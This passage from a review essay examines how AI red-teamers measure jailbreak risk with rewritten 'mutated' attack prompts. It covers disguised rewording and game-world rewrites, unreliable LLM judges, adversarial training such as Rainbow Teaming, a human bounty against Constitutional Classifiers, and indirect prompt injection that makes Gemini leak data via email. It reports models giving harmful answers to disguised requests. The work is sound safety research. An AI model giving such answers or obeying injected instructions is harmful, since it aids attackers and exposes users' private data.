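Golchin and Wetter's rewrites changed the alarming words and also moved requests into invented settings, such as the world of a game. They didn't test the two changes separately, so their results don't show how much of the 84-point rise on AdvBench came from the change in wording. Zhang and colleagues tested changes in wording alone and found much smaller effects, although they changed only one word at a time.

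An invented setting may also change what the person is asking for. A plan that works in a game might be useless outside it, so a model that provides one hasn't necessarily helped with a crime. To address this objection, Golchin and Wetter counted a rewrite as successful only if the judge found the answer both unsafe and practical in the real world. But the judge was GPT-5.1, which had also written the rewrites. On a sample of 100 answers, it agreed with the majority of three human experts 90% of the time about safety and 94% about practicality. This agreement is less reassuring because most of the answers fell into one class, as Golchin and Wetter acknowledge, and a judge that always gave the more common verdict would also have agreed with the experts often. Separate evidence is needed to show that the rewrites kept their original intent.

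Anthropic got a very different result in a much larger test, reported in its 2026 system card (the report on a model's testing) for Claude Opus 4.6. It generated harmful requests in 14 areas and rewrote them to make the intent less explicit, using 5,000 English prompts per area. Opus 4.6 gave harmless responses to 99.18% of them, compared with 99.11% for the ordinary English test. Three earlier Claude models scored between 98.40% and 99.28% on the rewritten prompts. If those models had mainly been reacting to explicit wording, they should have done much worse.

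The two results are hard to reconcile because the tests differed in many ways. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model than any in Anthropic's comparison, gave harmful answers to 73.96% of the rewritten StrongREJECT requests. Newer training may have fixed the weakness. But Anthropic's rewriting was also milder, at least in the example it published. That request stays in the real world, and a careful reader can still see what it is for. It's plausible that the invented settings caused many of the harmful answers in the Golchin and Wetter study. To find out, somebody would have to apply both kinds of rewriting to the same requests and send them to the same models.

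The weakest part of the argument is Golchin and Wetter's claim that real attackers hide their intent and rarely use blunt language. They didn't collect any real attacks to check this. Attackers who expect a refusal have a reason to disguise their requests, but someone who has never been refused may ask directly.

Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were over three times as similar to one another as to the queries. This shows that the benchmarks don't resemble ordinary use, but attack tests aren't meant to. The comparison didn't measure how much the benchmarks differ from real attacks, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of those. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) argues that tests built on directly harmful requests miss real misuse, and cites an attack in Las Vegas that killed one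 person and injured seven. A single case can show that tests sometimes miss real misuse, but not how often they do.

The bluntness of the seeds also has a purpose. According to *Compositional Jailbreaking*, AdvBench was originally meant to test whether a single piece of attack text would work on many different harmful requests. That test, like the MLCommons benchmark, works better if models refuse most of the plain requests. Obviously harmful requests also make the judge's task easier. AdvBench becomes misleading when testers treat refusals of its plain requests as evidence that a model is safe.

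The rewrites in *Intent Laundering* are themselves mutated prompts. Golchin and Wetter used a language model to vary the seeds and found failures that the seeds had missed, which is what testers use mutation to do. Their results are evidence against using plain seeds, and against operators that leave the alarming wording in place, as a light paraphrase might, but they don't show that every mutated prompt has the same problem. Rewording doesn't change the choice of topics, though, so a set of variants can't cover a kind of harm that is missing from its seeds.

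The results support a narrower claim than the paper's opening complaint might suggest, but an important one. A low attack success rate on these seeds does not show that a model will refuse the same requests in other words. This holds even if some of the successful rewrites drifted from their original intent. If the judge had wrongly counted half of the successes on AdvBench, the rate would still have risen from about 4% to 44%.

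### Errors in both directions

Neither 3.86% nor 87.54% tells us how often real attackers would succeed. Suppose that a share b of their requests are as blunt as AdvBench's and that the rest work as well as the rewrites. Then

success rate = b × 3.86% + (1 − b) × 87.54%.

The rate is about 12% if nine out of ten requests are blunt, 46% if half are, and 79% if one in ten is. In all three cases the original prompts understate the risk and the rewrites overstate it, but the size of each error depends on b, the share of requests that are blunt, which nobody has measured.

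Test prompts understate risk when they are easier to refuse than what attackers send. They may be easier because their wording is alarming or because the model saw similar prompts in training. *GPT-Red (2026)*, which covers an attacking model trained through repeated contests with the models it attacks, notes that its machine-written test attacks are closer to the attacks produced in training than human red teamers' attacks are. Very obvious prompts may also let a model recognise that it is being tested.

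Developers have partly accepted this criticism. OpenAI reported in its GPT-5 system card that its standard test of harmful requests had become too easy to be useful, and introduced a harder one based on conversations representative of real use. According to the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI also replaced a jailbreak test based on StrongREJECT with conversations derived from red teaming. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, it also reports on cases where the danger comes from the context instead of an explicit request.

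A successful prompt overstates risk if attackers would seldom or never send it. A tester who keeps only the most successful rewrites will get a high attack success rate even if every rewrite depends on a strange construction that no attacker would think of. Such failures add little to the harm that people actually cause.

Choosing difficult prompts can inflate a failure rate even when every prompt is realistic. The GPT-5.5 card includes a test built from real conversations in which earlier models did poorly. GPT-5.5 broke the harassment policy in 17.8% of these cases. When OpenAI replayed a broadly representative sample of recent conversations, it estimated that only 0.056% of the model's responses might break the same policy, about one three-hundredth of the rate on the hard cases. Most conversations have nothing to do with harassment, so the lower figure doesn't show how often people who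 try to get abusive text succeed. The estimate also leaves out safeguards other than the model itself, and OpenAI warns that it may be significantly biased.

A single set of mutated prompts can contain both errors, with some variants that any model would refuse and others that no attacker would write. These errors may partly cancel, so the measured attack success rate could be close to the real one even though the prompts look nothing like real attacks. That agreement would be accidental and might disappear as soon as the developer changed the model.

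## The view that mutated attacks help repair a model but do not measure its risk

A tester can accept most criticisms of mutated prompts and still find them useful. On this middle view, a mutated prompt that gets a harmful answer is a reason to fix the model, but the share of mutated prompts that succeed is not an estimate of how often real attackers will succeed.

One valid example proves that a model has a weakness. But "this model gives harmful answers to 12% of attacks" is a claim about a whole population of attacks, and even a thousand examples can't support it unless we know how they were chosen. Chouldechova and colleagues accept that red teaming can serve as an "existence proof" and can turn up problems nobody had thought of. They object when testers turn the results into rates and compare them.

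### What an attack success rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues start with a medical trial. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, compared with 40% of those on the standard one. Calling the new treatment better extends these results to patients outside the trial, which depends on whether the trial's patients resemble them. It also assumes that three-year survival is the right measure, whatever the side effects or cost.

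Anyone who compares two attack success rates makes the same two leaps. To make them visible, Chouldechova and colleagues separate what a tester wants to know from what the tester can observe:

| What the tester wants | What the tester has |
|---|---|
| The target population: all the harmful requests of interest, each weighted by how often it occurs | A sample of seed prompts |
| The true criterion: a precise definition of a harmful answer, applied without mistakes | A judge |

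The tester also has to fix the conditions, such as what the attacker knows and how many attempts count as one attack. The quantity of interest is then

α = the probability that s(L(τ(P)); P) = 1, with P drawn from the target population,

where s is the true criterion and, as before, L is the system and τ the rewriting. The measured attack success rate puts the sample in place of the population and the judge J in place of s. If either is a bad substitute, more prompts won't help. A tester who rewrites every seed prompt a thousand times gets a more precise figure for the wrong population.

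One published set of 160 harmful prompts shows how poorly a sample can represent its target. Ten of the prompts were supposed to break OpenAI's rules on political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues checked them against the rules and found that complying would be a clear violation for only one. Seven were borderline, often because they only asked whether the model could do something, and two were harmless. The study that introduced the prompts had reported success rates above 80% in this category as evidence that the models ignored an explicit prohibition.

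Chouldechova and colleagues then give two conditions that are together enough to make a comparison of attack success rates meaningful. The first, conceptual coherence, requires that the two underlying quantities be worth comparing. The earlier comparison of 392 attempts with one fails this condition, however accurate the two rates are. Comparisons between different kinds of harm often fail it too, because prompts about one topic may be harder to refuse. This is a reason for caution about the MLCommons results, where attacks seemed to work much better for violent crimes than for hate. The second condition, measurement validity, requires that each measured rate be close to the quantity it is supposed to estimate.

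An attack success rate could still measure risk. Chouldechova and colleagues say that even rates for different kinds of harm would be comparable if the prompts for each reflected what people send to a deployed system. But the mix of mutated prompts depends on which seed prompts and mutation operators someone chose.

### A judge that is equally accurate on two systems

It might seem that using the same judge for two systems makes the comparison fair. Chouldechova and colleagues construct an example in which it doesn't. Both systems give harmful answers to exactly half of the attacks, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The error rates implied by their figures give these counts for 100 answers from each system:

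| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 50 | 50 |
| Harmful answers the judge flags | 38 | 45 |
| Safe answers the judge flags | 8 | 15 |
| Correct verdicts | 80 | 80 |
| Measured attack success rate | 46% | 60% |

The judge misses more of A's harmful answers and raises more false alarms about B's safe ones, so B looks considerably worse. In general, if the judge flags a share h of harmful answers and a share f of safe ones, then on average

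measured rate = h × α + f × (1 − α).

For A, h is 0.76 and f is 0.16. If those error rates held, A could give harmful answers to as many as 73% of attacks and still look safer than B, which gives them to 50%.

Solving the formula for the true rate gives α = (measured rate − f) / (h − f), which is 50% for both systems. To use it, a tester needs people to label a sample of each system's answers. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance for each system, and observe that jailbreak studies rarely do so.

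Scores from real judges differ by more than this. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which a rule-based judge put a jailbreak's success rate at 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a language model judge put it at 64% and 36%. The choice of judge therefore changed which model looked safer.

### Training a model on attacks against it

If the percentages are this unreliable, the main argument for mutated prompts is that they help repair models. The best-known early experiment is *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024). Its method fills a grid with attack prompts, one for each combination of ten kinds of harm and ten styles of attack. At each step, a language model takes a prompt from the grid and rewrites it for a different cell. A judge compares the target model's answers to the new prompt and to the one already in that cell, and the prompt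 that got the more harmful answer stays. After 2,000 steps against Llama 2-chat 7B, a small model that Meta released in 2023, about 92% of the prompts in a grid succeeded.

Samvelyan and colleagues made 15 grids, or 1,500 prompts. They trained the model to refuse the prompts in 12 of them and kept the other three for testing. Two automatic judges scored the results:

| Attacks on the model | Success before training | Success after training |
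|---|---|---|
| 300 held-out prompts, judged by GPT-4 | 92% | 0.3% |
| The same prompts, judged by Llama Guard | 95% | 0.7% |
| PAIR, a different attack method | 14% | 0% |
| A new Rainbow Teaming search against the trained model | 92% | 39% |

The model's scores on mathematics and general knowledge fell by less than one percentage point, so it hadn't just learned to refuse everything. Samvelyan (2024) adds in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* that Meta used the method to evaluate and improve the safety of Llama 3.

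The impressive 0.3% comes from an easy test, because the same process produced the training prompts and the held-out ones. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much that can matter for filters that detect attacks, by training them on 17 collections of harmful and ordinary prompts and leaving out one collection at a time. A filter scored a random attack above a random harmless prompt 99.6% of the time when its training data included prompts from every collection, but 91.2% of the time on collections it had never seen. The gap was between 8 and 16.5 points on all four language models Fomin used. Performance also varied widely among the omitted collections, with the filters catching 91% of AdvBench but only 43% of HarmBench.

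PAIR is a better test of whether the repair carries over to other attacks, because it has a language model revise an attack after each failure instead of filling a grid. But PAIR had succeeded only 14% of the time before training, so there was little to repair, and it is also a machine method. The most sobering result comes from the new search, which started afresh against the repaired model and still found successful attacks for 39% of the grid. The repair was real, but the 0.3% figure greatly understates the failures that remained.

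### Attacks of a different origin

More recent experiments give mixed results on whether such repairs carry over to other attacks. *Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) compared two machine attackers. The older one tended to settle on a few easy themes, such as finding out where somebody lives. The newer one periodically retrained the target model to refuse the attacks found so far and then started again, which pushed it towards other weaknesses. A model trained on the older attacker's prompts still gave harmful answers to about 31% of the newer one's, while a model trained on the newer attacker's prompts gave harmful answers to only 0.07% of the older one's. Both attackers were optimised against the same kind of automatic judge, so the result is better evidence that varied training attacks help than that they protect a model against people.

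*CHASE* (2026) changed only the source of the training attacks. Training on attacks from its own trained attacker reduced attack success by 43.2% on average across several attack methods, compared with 28.6% for training on attacks from PAIR. The model trained on PAIR's attacks resisted PAIR well but did badly against methods that work differently. *Antares-Smaug* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Training on four families of attack cut the success rate of similar but unseen families from 33.4% to 3.4%, but the rate for families that relied on unusual characters or on flooding the model fell only from 25.4% to 20.2%. Training on just one of the four families raised the success rate of one unseen kind of flooding attack by 6.2 points.

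*AttentionSwitch* (2026) suggests the opposite. It tested a defence that adjusts selected components inside a model instead of retraining all of it. One version was trained on plain harmful requests, another on jailbreaks written by people and a third on machine-optimised attacks. They rejected 96.4%, 98.3% and 97.2% of attacks on average, about the same as a version trained on all three kinds. Perhaps almost any examples are enough to make a model refuse harmful requests more consistently if it can already recognise them. All the versions also refused 10% to 11% of the harmless requests in a test for excessive refusals, so some of their success may come from a general tendency to refuse.

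The repair was uneven in Gemini, a large commercial model. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) studies attacks that hide instructions in an email or document to make the model leak private information when it reads them. Google trained Gemini 2.5 on machine-made attacks and then searched for new attacks against it. Success rates were on average 47 percentage points lower than for Gemini 2.0. The training had included attacks that leak information by email but none that use the calendar. The success rate of the most successful method fell from 99.8% to 53.6% for email, but only from 100% to 94.6% for the calendar. Attacks that used strings of random text almost stopped working in both settings, so the repair carried over to the calendar for one kind of attack and hardly at all for another. Gemini 2.5 also differed from Gemini 2.0 in other ways, so it is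 hard to say how much the training contributed.

### From machine attacks to human ones

The most relevant question for real risk is whether training on machine-made attacks protects a model against human attackers. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini on attacks that another model generated during training. Its average score rose from 84.1% to 94.1% on 16 tests of whether it follows the right instructions when they conflict. The tests included human red teaming, but the average doesn't show how much of the gain came from it.

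In a harder test of the idea, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025, *Constitutional Classifiers*) wrote rules describing permitted and forbidden content about weapons of mass destruction. They had language models generate examples from the rules, then varied the examples using translation, paraphrase and known jailbreak methods. They trained filters for a model's inputs and outputs on the results. They then invited 405 people to attack the protected model, offering up to $15,000 for a single method that would get it to answer ten forbidden questions. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody got all ten answered in even half the detail an unprotected model would give.

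This is the best evidence that repair with synthetic attacks can hold up against human attackers who chose their own methods and had money at stake. But the protected prototype refused far more harmless requests than later versions did, which probably made it harder to break, and the participants still extracted some harmful information.

Later attackers did better. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 serious failures in 695,000 queries against a system of the same design. The attackers exploited the fact that one filter checked only the input and the other only the output. The developers replaced the pair with a single filter that checks the answer together with the question, and the next round of testing found two serious failures in 226,000 queries. At the old rate one would expect about four, so chance could explain the drop. The nature of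 the repair matters more to the argument here than the size of the drop. The developers changed which text the filter checked, and they reused their standard input filter for the new role without special training. Adding more variants of known attacks to the training data might never have exposed the problem.

### When repair lowers risk without a calibrated score

People who trust mutated prompts can reply that a repair doesn't need an accurate percentage to be worthwhile. Let wᵢ be the share of real attacks that belong to kind i, and pᵢ the probability that such an attack succeeds. Then

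change in the real success rate = Σ wᵢ × (pᵢ after − pᵢ before).

If training lowers some of the probabilities and raises none, the real rate cannot go up, whatever the shares are. Repeated rounds should lower it further, as new searches find what earlier ones missed. Software engineers similarly argue that mutants can lead testers to write better tests, even where the mutation score correlates only weakly with the real faults the tests catch.

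Their opponents can use the same formula, which gives the direction of the change but not its size, because the size depends on the unknown shares. Suppose real attackers used only the two groups of attacks in *Antares-Smaug* described above. If nine in ten of their attacks were like the training attacks, the repair would cut their success rate from 32.6% to 5.1%. If only one in ten were, the rate would fall from 26.2% to 18.5%, and most of the developer's effort would have gone into attacks that are seldom used. The shares can also change after the repair, because an adaptive attacker will switch to attacks that still work. If all attackers switched to the unusual characters and flooding, the rate would be 20.2% in both cases. The condition that no probability rises can also fail, as it did for one of the flooding attacks.

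This evidence supports using mutated attacks to repair a model more strongly than it supports using their success rates to measure its risk. But showing that training made the model safer still requires comparing attack success rates before and after, so the conditions that Chouldechova and colleagues set out apply. In particular, testers have to check the judge on both versions of the model, because training changes how a model writes its answers and may change how often the judge gets them wrong. Developers can meet these conditions without knowing how often real attackers use each method, but they do need test attacks from a source that wasn't used in training. Otherwise they may learn only that the model now refuses the kind of prompt their own mutation operators produce.

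## Does the mutated prompt still ask for harm, and does the answer supply it?

Testers have to recognise failures both to repair a model and to measure its risk. A mutated prompt reveals a failure only if it still asks for something harmful and the model's answer provides it. Software engineers have a similar problem with equivalent mutants, which are altered programs that behave exactly like the original. Tests can't detect the change, so the tests wrongly appear to have gaps.

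### Why some equivalent mutants always remain

A method that could identify every equivalent mutant would also have to solve a problem that Alan Turing proved unsolvable in 1936, which is to tell for any program whether it will eventually stop. Take any program Q and put it inside a function:

```
f(x):
    run Q
    return 0
```

A mutation operator now changes the 0 to a 1. If Q stops, the original returns 0 and the mutant returns 1. If Q runs forever, neither returns anything, so the mutant is equivalent. Anyone who could always recognise an equivalent mutant could therefore tell whether Q stops.

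Engineers can still settle many individual cases. If the original and the mutant always finish running, engineers can also run both on one input after another. This will eventually expose any difference, but if the mutant is equivalent, the search continues forever with no signal that the engineer should stop.

Shu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection*, cite estimates that between 4% and 39% of mutants in real projects are equivalent. If a share e of the mutants is equivalent and the tests detect a share d of the others, then leaving the equivalent ones in the count gives

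measured score = d × (1 − e).

Perfect tests would score 96% at the low end of that range and 61% at the high end. Two teams with equally good tests could get very different scores if one team's program produces more equivalent mutants. Two sets of tests run on the same mutants would still be ranked correctly, because both scores shrink by the same factor.

The distortion is worse for an engineer who looks only at the mutants that the tests did not detect. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 mutants are equivalent and that the tests detect 90% of the other 900. Then 190 mutants go undetected, and more than half of these apparent gaps in the tests are false, because 100 of the 190 mutants are equivalent.

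### Filtering mutants with a language model

*Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Meta used in late 2024 to write tests against privacy faults. The system prompts a language model to plant a fault similar to one that developers had found before, then to judge whether the original and changed versions of the code will always behave the same way. If the model answers no, the system prompts it to write a test that passes on the original version and fails on the changed one.

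To check the filter, the team examined 381 mutants by hand and judged 137 of them (36%) equivalent. The filter had caught 65 of these, a recall of 0.47. It had also labelled 17 other mutants equivalent, so its precision, the share of its "equivalent" labels that were right, was 0.79. Both figures count "unsure" as equivalent.

Many of the misses occurred because the model that was supposed to plant a fault had only added a comment describing one, as it did in 93 of the 381 mutants. The code's behavior was unchanged, but the comment could cause the filter to misclassify the mutant. When Meta removed the added comments and discarded any mutant whose code then matched the original, precision rose to 0.95 and recall to 0.96.

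Foster and colleagues don't credit the language model with this improvement. Most of the mutants were either obviously different from the original or obviously the same, and the human assessor had to think noticeably longer about only 10 of them. The high figures are good evidence that a plain text comparison removes the easy cases, but they provide little evidence about hard ones.

Mistakes also mattered little at Meta. Its engineers reviewed a test only after a computer had confirmed that it caught a fault, so an undetected equivalent mutant wasted computing time but not the engineers' time. Testers of language models, however, have no mechanical way to confirm harm.

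Shu and colleagues have since compared models trained specially to recognise equivalent mutants with models that were only prompted to do so. On mutants of Java programs, the best trained model had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 86.6%, compared with 53.6% for GPT-4. On C programs, the scores were 91.6% and 19.4%. GPT-4 is old, so the gap may be smaller now. The trained models' scores may also be too high, because the team randomly split mutants of the same few dozen programs between training and testing. Also, 83% of the C mutants were equivalent, more than twice the highest share the team cites for real projects.

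### What can go wrong with a rewritten prompt

A mutation that changes a word or two may turn a request for a way to hurt someone into a harmless question on the same topic. If the model answers, the tester records a failure that never happened, and if it refuses, the tester credits the safeguard with stopping an attack when there was none.

A rewritten prompt can also nearly duplicate another. Wang and colleagues distinguish equivalent mutants from duplicates, whose code is identical to the original or to another mutant. A computer can find duplicates by comparing text. Near-duplicate prompts are harder to find because they can test the same weakness in different words, and a tester who misses them may count that weakness many times.

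An answer can look like compliance without helping an attacker. A model may produce confident instructions that don't work, turn the request into a joke, or discuss the subject without giving usable help.

### From 312 apparent failures to 19

Moshood and colleagues took precautions against all three problems. Their 97 seed prompts came from SORRY-Bench, a public collection of requests that models are expected to refuse. Sixty-two of the prompts concerned violent or otherwise harmful content, 22 fairness and bias, and 13 mental health and self-harm.

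The seven mutation operators replaced words with near-synonyms, inserted an adjective or adverb, deleted one, changed the first person to the third, changed the third person to the first, paraphrased the whole request, or swapped one social group for another. A program chose prompts and operators at random and put each acceptable result back into the pool, so a prompt could go through several operators in a row. Each rewrite had to pass four automatic checks:

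| Check | Reason to reject a rewrite |
|---|---|
| Grammar | A model trained to judge grammar scored it below 0.5 out of 1 |
| Naturalness | Its wording was more than twice as improbable as the seed's, as measured with the language model GPT-2 |
| Meaning | Its similarity in meaning to the seed was below 0.80, where 1 is identical |
| Novelty | Its text was more than 95% similar to the seed or to the prompt it came from |

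The team later raised the threshold for similarity in meaning to 0.85 and kept only rewrites whose words differed enough from the seed and from one another. They skipped the meaning check for rewrites that swapped social groups, because the swap was supposed to change the meaning.

The four checks test whether a prompt is grammatical, natural, new and on the same topic as its seed, but not whether it asks for anything harmful. The team used a classifier to remove harmless rewrites at the end, but it removed only 13. They didn't apply it to fairness and bias prompts, where they had seen it mistake harmful prompts for harmless ones.

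Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each received all 1,836 mutated prompts, for a total of 3,672 answers. In 3,417 of these, the model had refused the original seed, so its answer could have changed from refusal to compliance. Three automatic judges voted on each answer, and three researchers then reviewed every apparent failure.

| | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that could count as failures | 1,798 | 1,619 | 3,417 |
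| Flagged by the automatic judges | 126 (7.0%) | 186 (11.5%) | 312 (9.1%) |
| Confirmed by people | 8 (0.4%) | 11 (0.7%) | 19 (0.6%) |

The researchers first checked whether each rewritten prompt had kept its harmful intent. If it had, or if they couldn't tell, they then checked whether the answer really complied. Only 6.1% of the flagged cases still counted as failures after these checks, so the failure rate before checking was about 16 times the rate afterwards.

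| Result of the review | Cases |
|---|---|
| The rewrite had lost its harmful intent | 159 |
| The rewrite had or may have kept its intent, but the answer did not comply | 94 |
| The reviewers could not settle the case | 40 |
| Confirmed failure | 19 |

Lost intent was therefore the larger problem. The judges may have misread more than 94 answers, though, because nobody reviewed the answers to the 159 prompts that had lost their intent. Even if all 40 unsettled cases were real failures, the rate would be only 1.7%. The count of 19 real failures could also be too low for these prompts, because the reviewers looked only at answers the judges had flagged and would have missed any harmful answer that the judges took for a refusal.

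### Why the invalid prompts ended up among the failures

The researchers examined a general sample of 150 mutated prompts and found that 134 (89.3%) had kept their harmful intent. Among the 312 flagged cases, only 88 (28.2%) clearly had.

The same thing happens with equivalent mutants, which are a small share of all mutants but a large share of those that escape detection. Models tend to answer harmless questions, so prompts that have lost their harmful intent are overrepresented among the apparent failures. If the sample is typical, about 365 of the 3,417 answers were responses to such prompts. The judges flagged at least 159 of these, or roughly 44%. People confirmed only 19 failures among the other 3,050 or so. A tester can therefore find that nine in ten prompts in a random sample still ask for harm and still have a list of failures that is mostly wrong.

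Human review also changed which subject looked worst. The judges flagged 209 answers about fairness and bias, two thirds of the total, but people confirmed only five of them. They confirmed 13 of the 43 flagged answers about violent or otherwise harmful content, and one of the 60 about mental health and self-harm. A developer who relied on the judges would have worked on bias first, although most of the confirmed failures involved violent or otherwise harmful content.

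Repeating the test would not have exposed the mistake, because a model will reliably answer a harmless question and a judge can make the same error every time. Moshood and colleagues sent each flagged prompt to the same model four more times, and the judges counted about 80% of the new answers as compliance.

The 19 failures also came from only 11 of the 167 combinations of model and seed that could have produced one. The failure rate is therefore 0.6% per rewritten prompt but 6.6% per combination, and a tester has to say which rate they are reporting.

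These failures contradicted six of nine published safety claims, but that count depends heavily on how the developer worded the claims and which seeds the reviewers matched to each. Four of the six claims are about how Claude Opus 4.8 handles mental health and self-harm. People confirmed only one failure by that model in this area, so one answer must have contradicted all four claims. Six confirmed failures by the same model on violent or otherwise harmful content contradicted neither of the two claims tested there.

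### How well judges agree with people

Precision and recall also describe how a judge distorts an attack success rate. Here precision is the share of flagged answers that are really harmful, and recall is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags. Then

measured rate / true rate = recall / precision.

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares four judges with the majority verdict of human labellers on 596 answers. A classifier built to judge jailbreaks had a recall of 0.974 and a precision of 0.835, so it would overstate the rate of successful jailbreaks by about 17%. Three small general-purpose language models would understate it. The one with the highest precision, 0.94, had a recall of 0.174 and would report less than a fifth of the true rate.

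*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six commonly used judges on two sets of answers with human labels. The best was JADES, which breaks a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer on each. It agreed with the human labels 92.3% of the time on the first set and 95.2% on the second. The team that created JADES also created the first set, but JADES came top on the second as well.

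A high rate of agreement with human labels can hide many errors. The second set contains 330 answers, of which people had labelled 73 as successful attacks, so a judge that never flagged anything would agree with them 78% of the time. The judge from JailbreakBench, which gives a single overall verdict, agreed 85.5% of the time. Mu's figures imply that it flagged 85 answers and was right about 55 of them. It put the attack success rate at 26%, fairly close to the human figure of 22%, because its false alarms and misses partly cancelled out. But more than a third of the answers it flagged weren't successful attacks, which matters to anyone who wants to use them to repair the model.

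When real failures are rare, even a good judge can be wrong about most of the answers it flags. On the first set, where about half of the answers were successful attacks, JADES caught about 90% of those and wrongly flagged 5.8% of the rest. Suppose it kept those error rates in a test where only 0.6% of answers were harmful, as in the study by Moshood and colleagues. It would flag about 6% of answers, and more than nine in ten of those flags would be wrong. Plain refusals are easier to judge than most of the answers in such sets, so the real error should be smaller. Still, the 19 out of 312 could occur without unusually bad judges. As models get safer, false alarms make up more of the apparent failures unless the judges improve at the same pace.

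### Judges that look for different things

Some disagreements between judges come from different ideas of harm. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or relied on whatever their classifier or judging prompt counted as harm.

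The team then applied eight judges to the same 1,040 answers from two Llama models. One of the researchers had labelled 48 of these answers as successful attacks. The judges' agreement with the researcher's labels, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.21 to 0.81, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. All eight judges agreed on 928 answers, nearly all of them unsuccessful attacks. The 112 answers on which they split included 39 of the 48 successful attacks.

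OpenAI's moderation tool did worst. It looks at the answer alone, and it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. It also has no category for misinformation, so it missed many answers to requests for fake news. With a 1-to-5 scale, the success rate depended on the cutoff. Counting scores of 3 or higher as successes gave a rate of 4.6%, while counting only 5s gave 1.3%.

These differences can change which model looks safer. By the human labels, attacks succeeded on 4.2% of requests to Llama 2 and 5.0% of requests to Llama 3, which is no real difference. The moderation tool made Llama 3 look about twice as vulnerable as Llama 2, while the HarmBench classifier made it look less than half as vulnerable, though that second gap could be due to chance.

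A larger comparison is more encouraging. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) reports that a keyword search and a language model judge gave different success rates for 79 models but ranked them similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.87. The results are compatible if judges can distinguish a very weak model from a very strong one but not two nearly equal models. Agreement between two judges doesn't establish that either agrees with people.

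### Whether the answer has to work

*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 22 people who create or use collections of attack prompts. Several found it hard to tell apparent harm from actual harm. One said that "jailbreaks aren't always as harmful as they seem" and gave the example of a model that answers a question about bombs with inaccurate or fictional instructions. Testers have to decide whether such an answer is a failure because the model went along with the request, or only if the instructions would work. Models also gave answers that opened with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for.

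Another interviewee pointed out that only professionals can assess whether instructions for making a poison gas are accurate. None of the 22 interviewees had worked on red teaming with experts from outside computer science. The number of chats can also be an obstacle. One interviewee had helped run a competition with more than two million, far too many to read. Fifteen were doctoral students and only three worked in industry, so large developers may check answers differently.

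Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) tried to automate the expert's part of the work in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*. Their method splits an answer into steps, searches the web for evidence that each step is correct and relevant, checks that the steps are in a workable order, and scores whether somebody could follow them. They applied it to a sample of answers that four public benchmarks had counted as successful attacks. On three of the four benchmarks, it rejected 22% to 51% of the sampled answers.

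Wu and colleagues also collected 154 answers from models that had deliberately answered wrongly instead of refusing. Five existing judging methods accepted between 57% and 96% of these as successful attacks. The new method accepted 42%, which is better but still high for answers that were meant to be wrong. They didn't check each answer independently, so some may have been more accurate than the models intended.

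JADES, which did best in Mu's comparison, accepted 79% of the deliberately wrong answers. The judge from StrongREJECT, which came second, accepted 96%. This may be because the people who labelled Mu's two sets also went by how complete and convincing an answer looked. A judge can agree closely with human labels and still be poor at recognising instructions that don't work, if the people who wrote the labels couldn't recognise them either. Wan and colleagues noticed this in their own labelling. A person with programming experience can tell whether code would run, but may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country.

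Whether useless answers should count as failures depends on what the test is for. A model that tries to help with a weapon but gets the chemistry wrong has a weak safeguard, and a more capable successor might get it right. A developer who wants to fix the safeguard should therefore count that answer, but someone estimating how much harm attackers will do should not. Wan and colleagues counted instructions for weapons or hacking even if they wouldn't work, but counted fake news only if it could plausibly cause harm.

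A written standard seems to help raters agree. Maple and colleagues score answers separately for whether they legitimise harm and whether they enable it, and found that their human raters agreed with one another more than expected.

### What checking by hand leaves open

Human reviewers disagree too. The three researchers who reviewed the 312 flagged cases had a kappa of 0.557, which is usually described as moderate agreement. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which compares how well models resist jailbreaks, two reviewers rated whether the attacker's goal in each prompt was achievable and harmful. They disagreed about some prompts on chemicals and explosives, where the procedures and materials also have legitimate uses and the prompts deliberately leave the purpose unstated.

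*AI Security Leaderboard* counts a jailbreak only if it works on at least 75% of the prompts, which limits the effect of a few doubtful prompts on the result. It also reports that, without a jailbreak, the models refused almost all of these prompts and classed them as harmful. This is weaker evidence that the prompts ask for harm, because models also refuse harmless requests that contain alarming words.

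More careful reviewing could reduce these disagreements, but it could not establish that an attacker would ever trigger a confirmed failure. Moshood and colleagues produced their prompts by applying operators at random. All 150 prompts in the sample had passed the checks for grammar and naturalness, but reviewers found only 99 of them understandable. A harmful answer to a garbled prompt reveals a real weakness, but it doesn't show whether people who want that answer would try anything similar.

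Reviewers can also throw out prompts that attackers would use, because a request written to look innocent may seem to have lost its harmful intent. That judgment will usually be right when a test uses random synonyms and paraphrases, but it could remove some of the most realistic attacks when the prompts deliberately hide their purpose.

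## Do the rewriting rules produce the kinds of attack that occur?

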